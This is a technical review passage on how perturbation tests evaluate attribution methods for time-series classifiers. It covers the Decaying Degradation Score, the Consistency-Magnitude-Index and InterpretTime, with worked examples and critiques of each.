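Most early tests on time series, including the Attribution Stability Indicator, changed only the points that an attribution ranked highest. In *Perturbation Effect*, Šimić, Sabol and Veas (2022) argued that the usual measure, the area under the MoRF curve, is misleading when used this way. They wanted tests to include a second run that replaces the least relevant points first, and to compare the curves from both runs. Baer and colleagues credit them with the first use of the degradation score, the average gap between those curves, on time series. In 2025, Šimić, Sabol and Veas published a much larger version of the study, with a new score and 23 perturbation methods.

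### What the MoRF curve hides

Šimić and colleagues describe four problems with the MoRF area, and three of them are visible in the shape of the curves. The table illustrates these three with made-up scores, below a case in which everything works. A lower MoRF area is better.

| Situation | MoRF scores | LeRF scores | MoRF area | Degradation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution and replacement values both work | 1, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 1, 1, 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
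| Replacement values too extreme | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0.4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Attribution random | 1, 0.9, 0.75, 0.6, 0.45 | 1, 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| Attribution reversed | 1, 1, 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 | 1, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.93 | −0.64 |

Extreme replacement values give the best MoRF area in the table, but the LeRF curve falls almost as quickly, which is a sign of distribution shift. Šimić and colleagues saw this in their first experiments, where a probability of 1 dropped to 0 after minimal changes, whether or not the changed points were relevant.

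A random attribution can also produce a believable MoRF curve, because most classifiers lose confidence as more of the series is removed. Its randomness is detectable only by comparing that curve with the LeRF curve, which follows nearly the same path.

If an attribution ranks features backwards, the MoRF curve alone makes it look worse than random without showing why. Using both curves makes the reversal obvious, and it may be easy to fix by reversing the ranking.

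The fourth problem comes from averaging. A method with a MoRF area of 0.2 on half the series and 0.8 on the other half has the same average as a method that scores 0.5 on every series. If the bad half is one class, such as the faulty engines, the average hides the method's poor results on that class.

Only some of these problems are arguments for the LeRF order. Earlier researchers often included a random ranking, which already exposes extreme replacement values and meaningless attributions. Averaging also hides inconsistent results when the degradation score is used. A degradation score near 0 can result from either the attribution or the replacement values, so finding the cause still requires trying other attribution methods with the same values. The LeRF curve is most useful when a ranking is reversed, and it takes no more computation than the curve for a random ranking.

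### Giving the early steps more weight

The degradation score treats a gap at the first replacement the same as a gap at the twentieth. Šimić and colleagues think early gaps say more about whether the ranking is right, because they involve the points ranked highest and lowest. Their Decaying Degradation Score (DDS) therefore weights the gaps:

$$\mathrm{DDS} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (L_i - M_i)\left(\frac{n-i+1}{n}\right)^3$$

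$L_i$ and $M_i$ are the LeRF and MoRF scores at position $i$ on the curves, and $n$ is the number of positions, counting the untouched series as the first. The two curves start at the same height, so the first gap is always 0. No other gap can exceed 1, which gives the largest possible DDS:

$$\mathrm{DDS}_{\max} = \sum_{i=2}^{n}\left(\frac{n-i+1}{n}\right)^3 = \frac{1}{n^3}\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}k^3 = \frac{1}{n^3}\left(\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{(n-1)^2}{4n}$$

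Dividing by this maximum turns the DDS into a weighted average of the gaps, which lies between −1 and 1. With 20 replacement steps, $n$ is 21 and the maximum is 4.76. The first step has 18% of the weight, the first five have 67%, and the last ten have 7%.

For the dog photograph with a degradation score of 0.618, $n$ is 6, and the weights shrink quickly.

| Regions replaced | Gap | Weight | Gap × weight |
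|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.579 | 0.231 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.296 | 0.204 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.125 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.037 | 0.026 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.002 |

The products add up to 0.564. The maximum is 25/24, or 1.042, so the normalised DDS is about 0.54. If the same five gaps were in reverse order, the degradation score would still be 0.618, but the DDS would rise to 0.60.

As a side effect, the weighting makes the score depend even more on how many inputs the classifier uses. Suppose a series has 40 regions, the classifier relies equally on ten of them, and a perfect attribution ranks those ten first. Over 20 steps, the MoRF score falls by 0.1 per step until it reaches 0, while the LeRF score stays at 1. The degradation score is 0.78, but the DDS is only 0.44. If the classifier relied on just one region, a perfect attribution would score 1 on both.

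Šimić and colleagues acknowledge that a DDS of 1 is rare because it requires a single decisive input. For the same reason, DDS values can't be compared safely between datasets or networks, even though they no longer need a random ranking as a reference.

### Combining size and consistency

To measure how consistently an attribution method works, Šimić and colleagues use the Perturbation Effect Size (PES), which is the share of series with a positive DDS minus the share with a negative one. The 2022 version used the sign of the ordinary degradation score instead. If the DDS is positive for 1,000 of FordA's 1,320 test series, negative for 300 and 0 for 20, the PES is (1,000 − 300)/1,320, or 0.53.

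The PES ignores the size of the gaps. A perturbation method that barely changes the series might produce a DDS of 0.02 on nearly every one, and the PES would still be close to 1. The Consistency-Magnitude-Index (CMI), new in the 2025 study, guards against this by taking the harmonic mean of the PES and the mean DDS:

$$\mathrm{CMI} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{2}{|\mathrm{DDS}|^{-1} + |\mathrm{PES}|^{-1}} & \text{if } \mathrm{DDS}\cdot\mathrm{PES} \ge 0 \\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

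A mean DDS of 0.02 and a PES of 0.9 give a CMI of 0.04, whereas their ordinary average would be 0.46. CMI is the harmonic mean of the two scores, so it can never exceed twice the smaller one.

If the DDS and the PES have opposite signs, the CMI is 0. Šimić and colleagues expect this mostly when both are close to zero, but it can also happen when the PES is large. Suppose an attribution method has a DDS of 0.05 on 89% of the series and −0.60 on the other 11%. Its mean DDS is −0.02 and its PES is 0.78, so its CMI is 0. A useless method would get the same score, but this one works slightly for most series and gets the order of importance badly wrong on the rest. This alone is a reason to report the DDS and the PES separately.

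### Averaging the rankings

Researchers can tell whether a perturbation method suits their data only after running the test, so Šimić and colleagues recommend trying several and ranking the attribution methods by CMI under each. They then average the ranks, weighting each perturbation method by the square of the highest CMI that any attribution method reached with it.

Their toy example has four attribution methods and two perturbation methods, uniform noise and the mean of the series.

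| Attribution method | CMI with noise | CMI with the mean | Weighted average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.0450 (2nd) | 0.4506 (1st) | 1.01 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.0412 (3rd) | 0.4247 (2nd) | 2.01 |
| Feature ablation | 0.0491 (1st) | 0.3099 (3rd) | 2.98 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.0251 (4th) | 0.1605 (4th) | 4.00 |

The weight is $0.0491^2 \approx 0.0024$ for noise and $0.4506^2 \approx 0.203$ for the mean. Integrated Gradients therefore gets

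$$\frac{2 \times 0.0024 + 1 \times 0.203}{0.0024 + 0.203} \approx 1.01.$$

The published figures for the top two methods, 1.017 and 2.017, contain a small arithmetic error. Noise carries only about 1% of the total weight, so it barely affects the result. A plain average of the ranks would also put Integrated Gradients first, but would move feature ablation ahead of Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation.

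### The 2025 experiment

Šimić and colleagues used five datasets: FordA, FordB, Wafer and the two sets of fetal ECGs, which they call ECG1 and ECG2. They tested five kinds of network:

- ResNet and InceptionTime, both convolutional;
- an LSTM;
- a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the simplest kind of neural network, in which each reading has its own weights;
- a vision transformer, an image network that they adapted to time series.

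For each dataset and kind of network, they trained 30 networks from different random starting points and kept the five that did best on the test set. The findings are therefore less likely to depend on one odd network than those of earlier studies that used a single network per dataset.

They divided every series into regions covering either 2.5% or 10% of its length and ranked the regions by the average relevance of their points. Each test stopped after replacing half of the series, but they ran both orders, so every region was replaced once. With the smaller regions, one series needed 40 altered copies for each pairing of an attribution method with a perturbation method. The full experiment, with 12 attribution methods (one of them random) and 23 perturbation methods, went through each test series 27,600 times.

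One check on the CMI compared a trained ResNet on FordA with an untrained one. The best perturbation method for the trained network was padding, which fills a region with the last reading before it. With padding, the highest CMI was 0.4507 for the trained network and 0.0008 for the untrained one. No perturbation method gave the untrained network a CMI above 0.0059.

They reason that an untrained network has learned nothing, so attributions for it should be noise. But some readings still affect the output of a network with random weights more than others, so an attribution for it could be correct. The scores are probably low because the output of an untrained network hardly changes, whichever readings the test replaces. The check shows that the CMI stays low when there is no effect to measure, but it doesn't show that a high CMI means a correct attribution.

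The random attribution is a better control. On the trained network with padding, it had a CMI of 0.0093, compared with 0.4507 for feature ablation. It also ranked last overall for every kind of network.

Two of the 23 perturbation methods applied to the same network use deliberately unreasonable replacement values, plus or minus 100 times the largest absolute value in the series. The highest CMI with either method was 0.0000.

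### Which replacement values worked

Averaged over all results, three perturbation methods performed best: zero, the mean of the series, and a new method called Laplace. Šimić and colleagues recommend them as defaults when little is known about the data or the network.

These are really two methods, since zero and the series mean are the same value in standardised data. Laplace is often close to them as well. It replaces each reading with

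$$x'_i = x_{i-1} - 2x_i + x_{i+1},$$

which measures how sharply the series bends at that point. On a steady slope such as 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 the new middle value is 0. On a jagged stretch such as 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 it is 2, so Laplace exaggerates noise. For the vision transformer on ECG1, zero scored 0.7729 and Laplace 0.7721. The agreement among the three defaults is therefore weaker support for them than it seems.

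The worst methods were two that smooth the series, a Gaussian blur and a Savitzky–Golay filter, which fits short curves to the data. On average they did no better than the deliberately unreasonable ones. Both remove noise and preserve the trend, so most of the evidence probably survives. This matches what Samek's team found for blurred photographs. Blurring worked better on the two Ford datasets, perhaps because the engine fault appears in the noise.

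The best method for a particular case was often not one of the defaults. The table lists the best method for ResNet on all five datasets and for the other networks on ECG1, using the smaller regions in every case.

| Network | Dataset | Best perturbation method | Highest CMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | FordA | Straight line across the region | 0.453 |
| ResNet | FordB | Mean of the region | 0.526 |
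| ResNet | ECG1 | Copy of the preceding stretch | 0.813 |
| ResNet | ECG2 | Copy of the preceding stretch | 0.718 |
| ResNet | Wafer | Laplace | 0.460 |
| InceptionTime | ECG1 | Zero or series mean | 0.716 |
| LSTM | ECG1 | Copy of neighbouring readings from both sides | 0.772 |
| MLP | ECG1 | Equal mix of reading and noise | 0.834 |
| Vision transformer | ECG1 | Zero or series mean | 0.773 |

ResNet and InceptionTime are both convolutional and about 95% accurate on ECG1, but the best replacement differs between them. Šimić and colleagues conclude that the right choice depends on what the network has learned to use as well as on the data. They found that the best replacement differs even between the two classes of FordA.

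Some of these wins are narrow. For ResNet on ECG1, copying the preceding stretch beat the third-best method by 0.041, and the standard deviation across the five networks was 0.036. The MLP results give firmer support, since the noise mixture scored 0.834 and zero scored 0.751, with standard deviations below 0.01.

If the conclusion holds, realistic replacement values may not be enough. A generative model trained on the data could fill a region with natural readings without removing the pattern that a given network uses. Šimić and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't test any generative model.

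Regions covering 10% of the series usually gave lower scores than smaller regions, and on FordA the best perturbation method's score fell by about 0.32. Šimić and colleagues suspect that large regions overwrite many irrelevant points together with the relevant ones. The cubic weights in the DDS are unlikely to be the cause. The weighted average share of the series removed is 11.5% with small regions and 16.5% with large ones, and this difference should raise the scores for large regions, because the gap between the two orders of removal is usually wider at the later point for a good attribution.

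A few methods gained from larger regions. Filling the gap with a cubic curve, for example, improved by 0.25 on ECG1. The ranking of attribution methods hardly changed with region size, except that Grad-CAM overtook feature ablation on the convolutional networks when the regions were large. Grad-CAM's blurry heatmaps probably fit large regions better.

### Which attribution methods ranked high

The next table shows average ranks, from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), over all datasets and both region sizes. It leaves out three methods that mostly ranked in the middle.

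| Attribution method | InceptionTime | ResNet | LSTM | MLP | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.7 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| DeepLIFT | 4.0 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 8.1 |
| Gradients | 5.1 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| LIME | 6.7 | 7.8 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| KernelSHAP | 8.0 | 7.8 | 5.7 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Random | 9.9 | 9.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.5 |

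Feature ablation ranked first on every network except the MLP. Grad-CAM works only on convolutional networks. In a separate ranking for the two convolutional networks tested, its average ranks were 1.8 and 1.7, close behind feature ablation's 1.2 and 1.6. Šimić and colleagues recommend both methods, with Integrated Gradients as a faster alternative to feature ablation. DeepLIFT shows why one shouldn't generalise from a single network, since it came second on ResNet but ranked above only the random attribution on the vision transformer.

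The study advises against KernelSHAP and LIME for networks that classify raw time series. On the trained ResNet with padding, KernelSHAP scored 0.0047, below the random attribution. KernelSHAP's settings may explain its poor performance. The study used the defaults of Captum, a software library of attribution methods, whose *KernelShap* takes 25 samples per explanation. A FordA series has 500 readings, and 25 samples can't determine a linear model with 500 coefficients.

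The ranking of attribution methods can be very different when there are fewer inputs. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) tested attributions for a language model that judges the sentiment of sentences averaging 19 words. One test deleted words and another added them back, and the difference between the two tests' scores equals the average gap between the LeRF and MoRF curves. The gap was 0.649 for LIME, 0.578 for SHAP and 0.469 for occlusion (feature ablation). The advice against KernelSHAP probably applies more to running it with few samples on hundreds of separate points than to the method itself.

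### Reversed rankings with high scores

The CMI uses the absolute values of the DDS and the PES. An attribution method with a mean DDS of 0.54 and a PES of 0.90 has a CMI of 0.675, and so does a method with −0.54 and −0.90, which marks the least relevant points as the most relevant. This is odd, because the failure to reveal such reversals was one of the four objections to the MoRF area, and the DDS and the PES both reveal them.

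Šimić and colleagues defend the choice by pointing out that a consistently reversed method still separates relevant points from irrelevant ones. However, only a user who knows about the reversal can correct for it. Someone who picks such a method because it tops a CMI ranking would misread its heatmap for every series.

Averaging over perturbation methods makes this worse. Suppose an attribution method has a DDS of 0.4 when readings are replaced with zeros and −0.4 when they are inverted. These results contradict each other, yet both could give the method a high rank. The study's main rankings use only the CMI, so they don't show whether a method's high rank includes reversals. Giving the CMI a minus sign when both of its parts are negative would solve the problem.

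Some apparent reversals also come from how a test handles signed attributions. Averaging within regions can cancel large scores, for instance when half the points in a region score 0.5 and the other half −0.5. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) uses one test that ranks points by absolute relevance and another that never perturbs points whose relevance is zero or negative. A point with a score of −0.5 could therefore be among the highest ranked in the first test but excluded from the second.

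### Choosing the test by its results

According to Captum's *Feature Ablation*, feature ablation by default replaces each reading separately with a baseline value such as 0. A perturbation test with zeros does nearly the same thing to whole regions, and this similarity may partly explain why feature ablation ranked first.

Ju, Zhang and colleagues take this argument furthest in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021). They point out that an AOPC test that deletes only one word is itself an attribution method, leave-one-out. They conclude that perturbation tests measure how similar two attribution methods are, not whether either is correct.

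They demonstrated the effect with three attribution methods on a language model that classifies film reviews. When the test deleted words, leave-one-out ranked first with an AOPC of 0.541, ahead of Marg at 0.477 and HEDGE at 0.466. When the test substituted words that a language model considered likely, Marg, which computes its scores with similar substitutions, ranked first. HEDGE ranked last in both tests, but first when the test used padding tokens, as HEDGE does.

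Part of feature ablation's advantage on the DDS follows from the definition. A version that replaced whole regions with the same values as the test would rank first the region whose removal lowers the class score most, and last the region whose removal lowers it least. No other ranking can have a larger gap at the first step. That step carries 18% of the weight with the smaller regions and 56% with the larger ones, where there are only five steps. Zhou and Shah similarly prove that occlusion always achieves the best possible score on two other measures, which remove one word at a time.

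The version in the 2025 experiment changed single readings, so it had no such guarantee. There is also good evidence against the claim that perturbation tests measure only a method's similarity to the test. On FordA with padding, which uses different replacement values from feature ablation, feature ablation scored 0.4507, well ahead of DeepLIFT in second place at 0.3355. On Zhou and Shah's sentences, occlusion ranked below LIME and SHAP once the test removed many words in succession. In the image tests of Blücher and colleagues, Shapley values still came first when their replacement values differed from the test's.

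The weighting of perturbation methods is harder to defend. It assumes that replacement values are good if some attribution method scores highly with them, and then gives those values more weight in deciding which attribution method is best. Suppose method A scores 0.60 and method B 0.30 with values that resemble A's own procedure, while A scores 0.30 and B 0.45 with other values. Each method ranks first once, but the weights are the squares of the top scores, 0.36 and 0.20, so A wins with an average rank of 1.36 against 1.64.

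The deliberately unreasonable replacements show that a high CMI can be misleading. They scored 0.0000 on FordA with ResNet, as they should, but did very well on the MLP when averaged over the datasets, although the results varied widely. The negative version also did very well on Wafer. An MLP has separate weights for every position, so an enormous spike may have very different effects depending on where it lands. An attribution that predicts those effects would get a high CMI without showing which of the real readings mattered. Šimić and colleagues suspect that the MLPs had overfitted and learned a false pattern, but didn't confirm it. Whatever the cause, squaring the CMI gives these replacements a large weight where they score well. Baer and colleagues also urge caution because the most effective perturbation methods often have the largest differences between classes.

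The MLP and Wafer are also where feature ablation did not rank first. Inverted readings and other drastic changes scored highest there, so replacements resembling feature ablation had less influence on the ranking. This fits the suspicion that the test favors feature ablation, although MLPs and Wafer are unusual in other ways too. Ranking the attribution methods again without the zero, series mean and Laplace replacements would be a simple way to check.

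## Training classifiers on corrupted series and averaging over perturbation methods, 2023 to 2025

Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, added noise to the training data from the start to prevent distribution shift. Other researchers leave the classifier unchanged and average the results over several perturbation methods, hoping that the methods' faults will cancel out.

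### Adding the noise during training

A network learns from its training series in small groups called batches. For every batch, Turbé and colleagues drew two numbers at random:

$$\gamma \sim U(0,\ 0.8), \qquad \beta \sim U(1,\ 7)$$

The parameter $\gamma$ is the share of readings to overwrite, and $\beta$ is the length of the blocks. With $\gamma = 0.3$ and $\beta = 5$, a series of 500 readings has 150 overwritten in about 30 blocks. The new values come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which fits standardised data. The perturbation test later uses the same noise. Turbé and colleagues limited $\gamma$ to 0.8 because attributions rarely gave positive scores to more than 80% of a series.

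Unlike ROAR, this approach uses only one network, so the perturbation test runs on the same network that the attributions explain. Training also adds the noise at random positions, so its position can't reveal the class.

Training on corrupted series makes a classifier familiar with noise but not with every arrangement of it, so Turbé and colleagues' conclusion that distribution shift can no longer explain any fall in the score is slightly too strong. An attribution may direct the noise at one continuous stretch of 100 readings or at dozens of isolated ones, and the random blocks of similar length used in training rarely produce either pattern.

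### The score drop and its two summaries

The test, which later papers call InterpretTime after its software library, measures how much of the original class score disappears:

$$\tilde{S}(\bar{X}) = \frac{S(X) - S(\bar{X})}{S(X)}$$

Here $X$ is the original series, $\bar{X}$ the corrupted one and $S$ the probability of the predicted class. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.45, the normalised drop is 0.5.

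The test overwrites only points with positive relevance. It starts with the top 5% of them, continues with the top 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%, and finally overwrites them all. The first summary measure is the area under the curve of the drop, plotted against $\tilde{N}$, the share of the whole series that the test has overwritten:

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{top}} = \int_0^1 \tilde{S}\, d\tilde{N}$$

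A larger area under the curve is better, because the curve shows the drop in the classifier's score rather than the score that remains. If an attribution gives positive scores to only 20% of the readings, its curve stops at 0.2, so Turbé and colleagues extend it horizontally to 1.

Suppose the drop for each of two attributions rises in a straight line to 0.8 and then stays there. It reaches 0.8 after 20% of the readings for the first attribution and after 60% for the second. The areas under the two curves are 0.72 and 0.56, so the measure rewards compactness as well as correctness.

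The second measure adds a run that overwrites the points with the lowest positive scores first:

$$F1 = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{top}}\,(1 - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{bottom}})}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{top}} + (1 - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{bottom}})}$$

The usual F1 score has a factor of 2 in the numerator. Without it, the highest possible value is 0.5.

Unlike the LeRF order in earlier work, this second run never overwrites points with zero or negative relevance. If an attribution gives positive scores only to the ten readings that a network uses, overwriting even the lowest-scoring of the ten should lower the class score. The F1 measure can therefore penalize a correct and very compact attribution.

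### Sampled Shapley values come first

Turbé and colleagues tested six attribution methods on a CNN, a transformer and a bidirectional LSTM, which reads each series forwards and backwards. They used a set of 6,877 ECGs, the FordA dataset and an artificial dataset. Each artificial example has six channels, two of which contain a short wave with a random frequency. The class depends on whether the two frequencies add up to at least 60, so the network has to recognise a pattern over time rather than rely on the average level of the readings.

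The table gives $\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{top}}$ for the artificial data, FordA and the ECGs, in that order. DeepLiftSHAP is a version of DeepLIFT that averages over several baselines.

| Attribution method | Bidirectional LSTM | CNN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.554 / 0.380 / 0.348 | 0.757 / 0.499 / 0.341 | 0.943 / 0.650 / 0.619 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.480 / 0.364 / 0.326 | 0.659 / 0.485 / 0.313 | 0.929 / 0.438 / 0.581 |
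| DeepLiftSHAP | 0.439 / 0.296 / 0.156 | 0.717 / 0.487 / 0.465 | 0.800 / 0.330 / 0.539 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.392 / 0.283 / 0.262 | 0.673 / 0.419 / 0.357 | 0.943 / 0.382 / 0.584 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.381 / 0.248 / 0.165 | 0.626 / 0.483 / 0.280 | 0.652 / 0.309 / 0.441 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.291 / 0.207 / 0.099 | 0.335 / 0.247 / 0.025 | 0.362 / 0.272 / 0.150 |
| Random | 0.302 / 0.181 / 0.088 | 0.312 / 0.214 / 0.047 | 0.407 / 0.248 / 0.156 |

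Sampled Shapley values came first or tied for first in eight of the nine cases, but they were the slowest to compute. On the CNN, DeepLiftSHAP had the better F1 score on all three datasets, so the best method sometimes depends on which of the two measures is used.

KernelSHAP scored below the random attribution in four cases and only slightly above it in the other five. This makes it a clear exception to Turbé and colleagues' claim that overwriting the most relevant points systematically caused a larger drop than overwriting random ones.

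They also checked whether the scores are accurate as shares of the prediction. If they are, overwriting points that hold 30% of the positive relevance should cause 30% of the total drop. This did not hold reliably for any of the methods. A reading with a score of 0.10 probably matters more than one with 0.05, but it doesn't necessarily account for 10% of the prediction. A perfect match was unlikely anyway, because the attributions used averages or real series as baselines and the test used noise. Still, the result supports treating attributions mainly as rankings, as most perturbation tests do.

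### When a good average hides failures

A high average drop can conceal many series on which the attribution failed. Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo (2024), in *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods*, found an example in a similar artificial dataset. When they overwrote the top 15% of points according to DeepLiftSHAP, the average drop was 0.66. The drop was large for series where those points lay in the decisive waves, but the prediction barely changed where they were scattered over the whole series.

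Wei and colleagues therefore plot the distribution of the drops at each level of corruption and describe its shape with two statistics. If $\kappa_i$ is the average of the $i$-th power of each drop's distance from the mean, then

$$\text{skewness} = \frac{\kappa_3}{\kappa_2^{3/2}}, \qquad \text{excess kurtosis} = \frac{\kappa_4}{\kappa_2^2} - 3.$$

Skewness is negative if most drops are large and a few are much smaller. Excess kurtosis is 0 for a normal distribution and positive for one with a sharp peak and long tails. Wei and colleagues call an attribution method robust if its skewness is strongly negative and its kurtosis strongly positive. They rescale both statistics to between 0 and 1 and compute an area for each over all levels of corruption.

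They tested six attribution methods on the artificial data and 20 public datasets, with the same three kinds of network. DeepLiftSHAP was the most robust on CNNs, and sampled Shapley values were the most robust on the other two. These methods also had the best average drops, so the new measures mostly confirmed the old ranking.

Looking at the whole distribution is a good idea, but skewness and kurtosis summarise it poorly. Neither changes if every drop is halved or shifted by the same amount, so they don't measure the size or spread of the drops. The table compares two made-up attribution methods.

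| Drops across the series | Mean | Standard deviation | Skewness | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread between 0.85 and 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0 | −1.2 |
| 0.9 for nine series in ten, 0.1 for the tenth | 0.82 | 0.24 | −2.7 | 5.1 |

The second method looks more robust on both statistics, although it fails on a tenth of the series and the first never fails. The standard deviation, or the share of series with a drop below 0.2, would measure robustness more directly.

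Kurtosis was also misleading in practice. On artificial data with added noise, KernelSHAP had the highest rescaled kurtosis of the six methods for the CNN and the LSTM, at 0.97 and 0.99. Yet its average drop was the lowest, and its distribution peaked sharply near zero. Wei and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend checking the average first. That would rule out KernelSHAP, but not the second method in the table, whose average is respectable.

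The network may also cause a small drop. If a series lies far from the boundary between two classes, removing some evidence may not change its prediction much. To examine this, Wei and colleagues trained a transformer to make less confident predictions for artificial series near the boundary. Its target for a series whose frequencies add up to 40, for example, was a probability of 0.75 for the lower class. The drops became more consistent, and Wei and colleagues report that the attribution methods ranked in the same order as before. How consistent an attribution method looks therefore depends partly on how the network was calibrated.

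### A committee of classifiers

Nguyen, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2023), in *Robust Explainer Recommendation for Time Series Classification*, left the training data unchanged and averaged over both perturbation methods and classifiers. They used four kinds of replacement value for the reading at time $t$:

- the local mean $\mu_t$, which is the average reading at that time across the dataset;
- local noise from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_t$ and the spread of the readings at that time;
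- the global mean $\mu$ of all readings in the dataset;
- global noise with the mean and spread of all readings.

Their five candidate classifiers were ResNet, a nearest-neighbour classifier and three fast methods designed for time series (ROCKET, MrSEQL and WEASEL 2.0). A classifier could serve as a "referee" if its accuracy was at least 90% or at least the average of the five.

For every combination of attribution method, replacement value and referee, the test overwrites a growing share of each series, most relevant points first, and records the referee's accuracy. The area under the accuracy curve is

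$$\mathrm{EAUC} = \frac{\Delta k}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\left(\mathrm{acc}_{i-1} + \mathrm{acc}_i\right),$$

where $\Delta k$ is the share overwritten per step and $q$ the number of steps. A smaller area is better. Nguyen and colleagues then rescale the areas for each pair of referee and replacement value, so that the best attribution method gets 0 and the worst gets 1. They average these values over all pairs, rescale the averages in the same way and subtract the result from 1. The final score, called Explanation Power, is always 1 for the best method and 0 for the worst.

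The first rescaling makes referees with different accuracies count equally, but it can turn tiny differences into large ones. Suppose two attribution methods and a random one have these areas with two referees:

| | Area, referee 1 | Area, referee 2 | Rescaled areas | Explanation Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.300 | 0.502 | 0, 1 | 0.5 |
| Method B | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.5, 0 | 1 |
| Random | 0.700 | 0.501 | 1, 0.5 | 0 |

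Method A is far better with referee 1, and all three methods score almost the same with referee 2, yet B wins because of a difference of 0.002. A would rank first on the plain averages, which are 0.401 for A and 0.500 for B. Nguyen and colleagues describe Explanation Power as comparable across datasets, but a score of 1 means only that a method was the best of those tested, even if all of them were bad.

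Their evidence for using several replacement values comes from artificial series in which the stretch that determines the class is known. On the hardest dataset, the correct attribution ranked sixth out of ten with a single perturbation method, such as the local mean, and first with all four. But they added the methods in a fixed order, from mild to extreme, so the improvement may come from the stronger replacements rather than from averaging.

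Part of the evidence for using several referees comes from a dataset of jumps recorded with a motion sensor. ResNet was 92% accurate on this dataset, but when it was the only referee, the random attribution ranked first. With all five referees, the random attribution had an Explanation Power of only 0.24.

On 15 real datasets, SHAP applied to ROCKET ranked first seven times and SHAP applied to MrSEQL four times. The random attribution beat the method under test in 43 of the 120 comparisons, more than a third. Nguyen and colleagues recommend filtering out methods that do worse than random.

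But a method can score worse than random and still be correct, because the framework tests attributions on classifiers other than the one they explain. On the Car dataset, ResNet was only 40% accurate, so the selection rule excludes it from the test classifiers, leaving MrSEQL, ROCKET and WEASEL 2.0. Integrated Gradients, which explained ResNet, scored 0. It may have correctly shown that ResNet relied on the wrong part of the series. In that case, removing that part would hardly affect the three test classifiers, which relied on better evidence.

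Nguyen and colleagues fairly describe their method as measuring how informative an attribution is for the classification task. The method is useful for finding the part of a series that distinguishes the classes, but it does not test whether an attribution is correct.

### InterpretTime without the noise training

Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2024) combined the two approaches in *Improving the Evaluation and Actionability of Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series*. They omitted the noise training so that they could use InterpretTime on ordinary classifiers, including ones with many input channels.

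The attribution methods scored almost the same on the artificial data when the original noise was the only replacement. As the corruption increased, all four classifiers eventually assigned every series to the same class. The outcome then depended more on which class a series started in than on which points the attribution ranked highest.

Serramazza and colleagues tried six replacements: the original noise, zero and the four used by Nguyen and colleagues. They discarded any replacement for which the attribution methods did not beat random scores by at least 15%, and averaged the results from the rest. On the artificial data, zero and the two means passed, and all three kinds of noise failed. The differences between attribution methods became much clearer. With ResNet, feature ablation scored 0.607 and the random attribution scored 0.321.

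The three remaining replacements gave nearly identical results, probably because the artificial waves oscillate around zero and have averages close to zero. Averaging over the three is therefore effectively the same as using a single perturbation method here. The 15% rule also selects replacements by how well the attribution methods perform with them, much like the weighting in the Consistency-Magnitude-Index.

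On recordings of people doing a military press, a weightlifting exercise, most of the replacements easily passed the 15% rule but still led to different results about which attribution method was best. In the worst case, a different method ranked first under each of three replacements. Averaging gives a single answer, but that answer depends on which replacements are included. Serramazza and colleagues describe the choice of replacement as an open problem.

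Their experiments also help explain KernelSHAP's poor results elsewhere. When it scored all 4,000 readings of an artificial example separately, it did no better than random (0.400 against 0.402 with MiniRocket, a faster version of ROCKET). When it scored between 5 and 20 segments per channel instead, it reached 0.415 against 0.255. This supports the suspicion that KernelSHAP had far too few samples for the number of inputs.

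In September 2025, *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* tested this version of InterpretTime more widely, again without noise training. It covered five datasets, four classifiers and four replacements: the original noise, global noise, the global mean and the local mean. SHAP itself fills in missing inputs with values called the background, and the study compared a background of zeros with one made from the average training series.

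For most combinations of dataset and classifier, the choice of background or replacement made little difference. GunPoint, a dataset of hand movements, was one exception. With attributions that used the average background, MiniRocket's accuracy fell slightly as the test overwrote more of the series, then rose again. The area under the drop curve was close to zero for these attributions, so the zero background looked better. But the average background scored better on a test that combines deletion and insertion and takes replacement values from another class.

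The rise in accuracy violates the test's assumption that removing more evidence makes the prediction worse. The attribution may be bad, or the noise may happen to resemble the correct class. Unless the classifier was trained on noisy series, we can't tell from the curve which explanation is right.

In two other cases, the replacements chose opposite winners:

| Dataset and classifier | Zero background better | Average background better |
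|---|---|---|
| Military press, MiniRocket | Original noise, global mean | Global noise, local mean |
| Stars observed by the Kepler telescope, ResNet | Global mean | Local mean |

With the Kepler data, the two kinds of noise gave nearly equal scores for both backgrounds.

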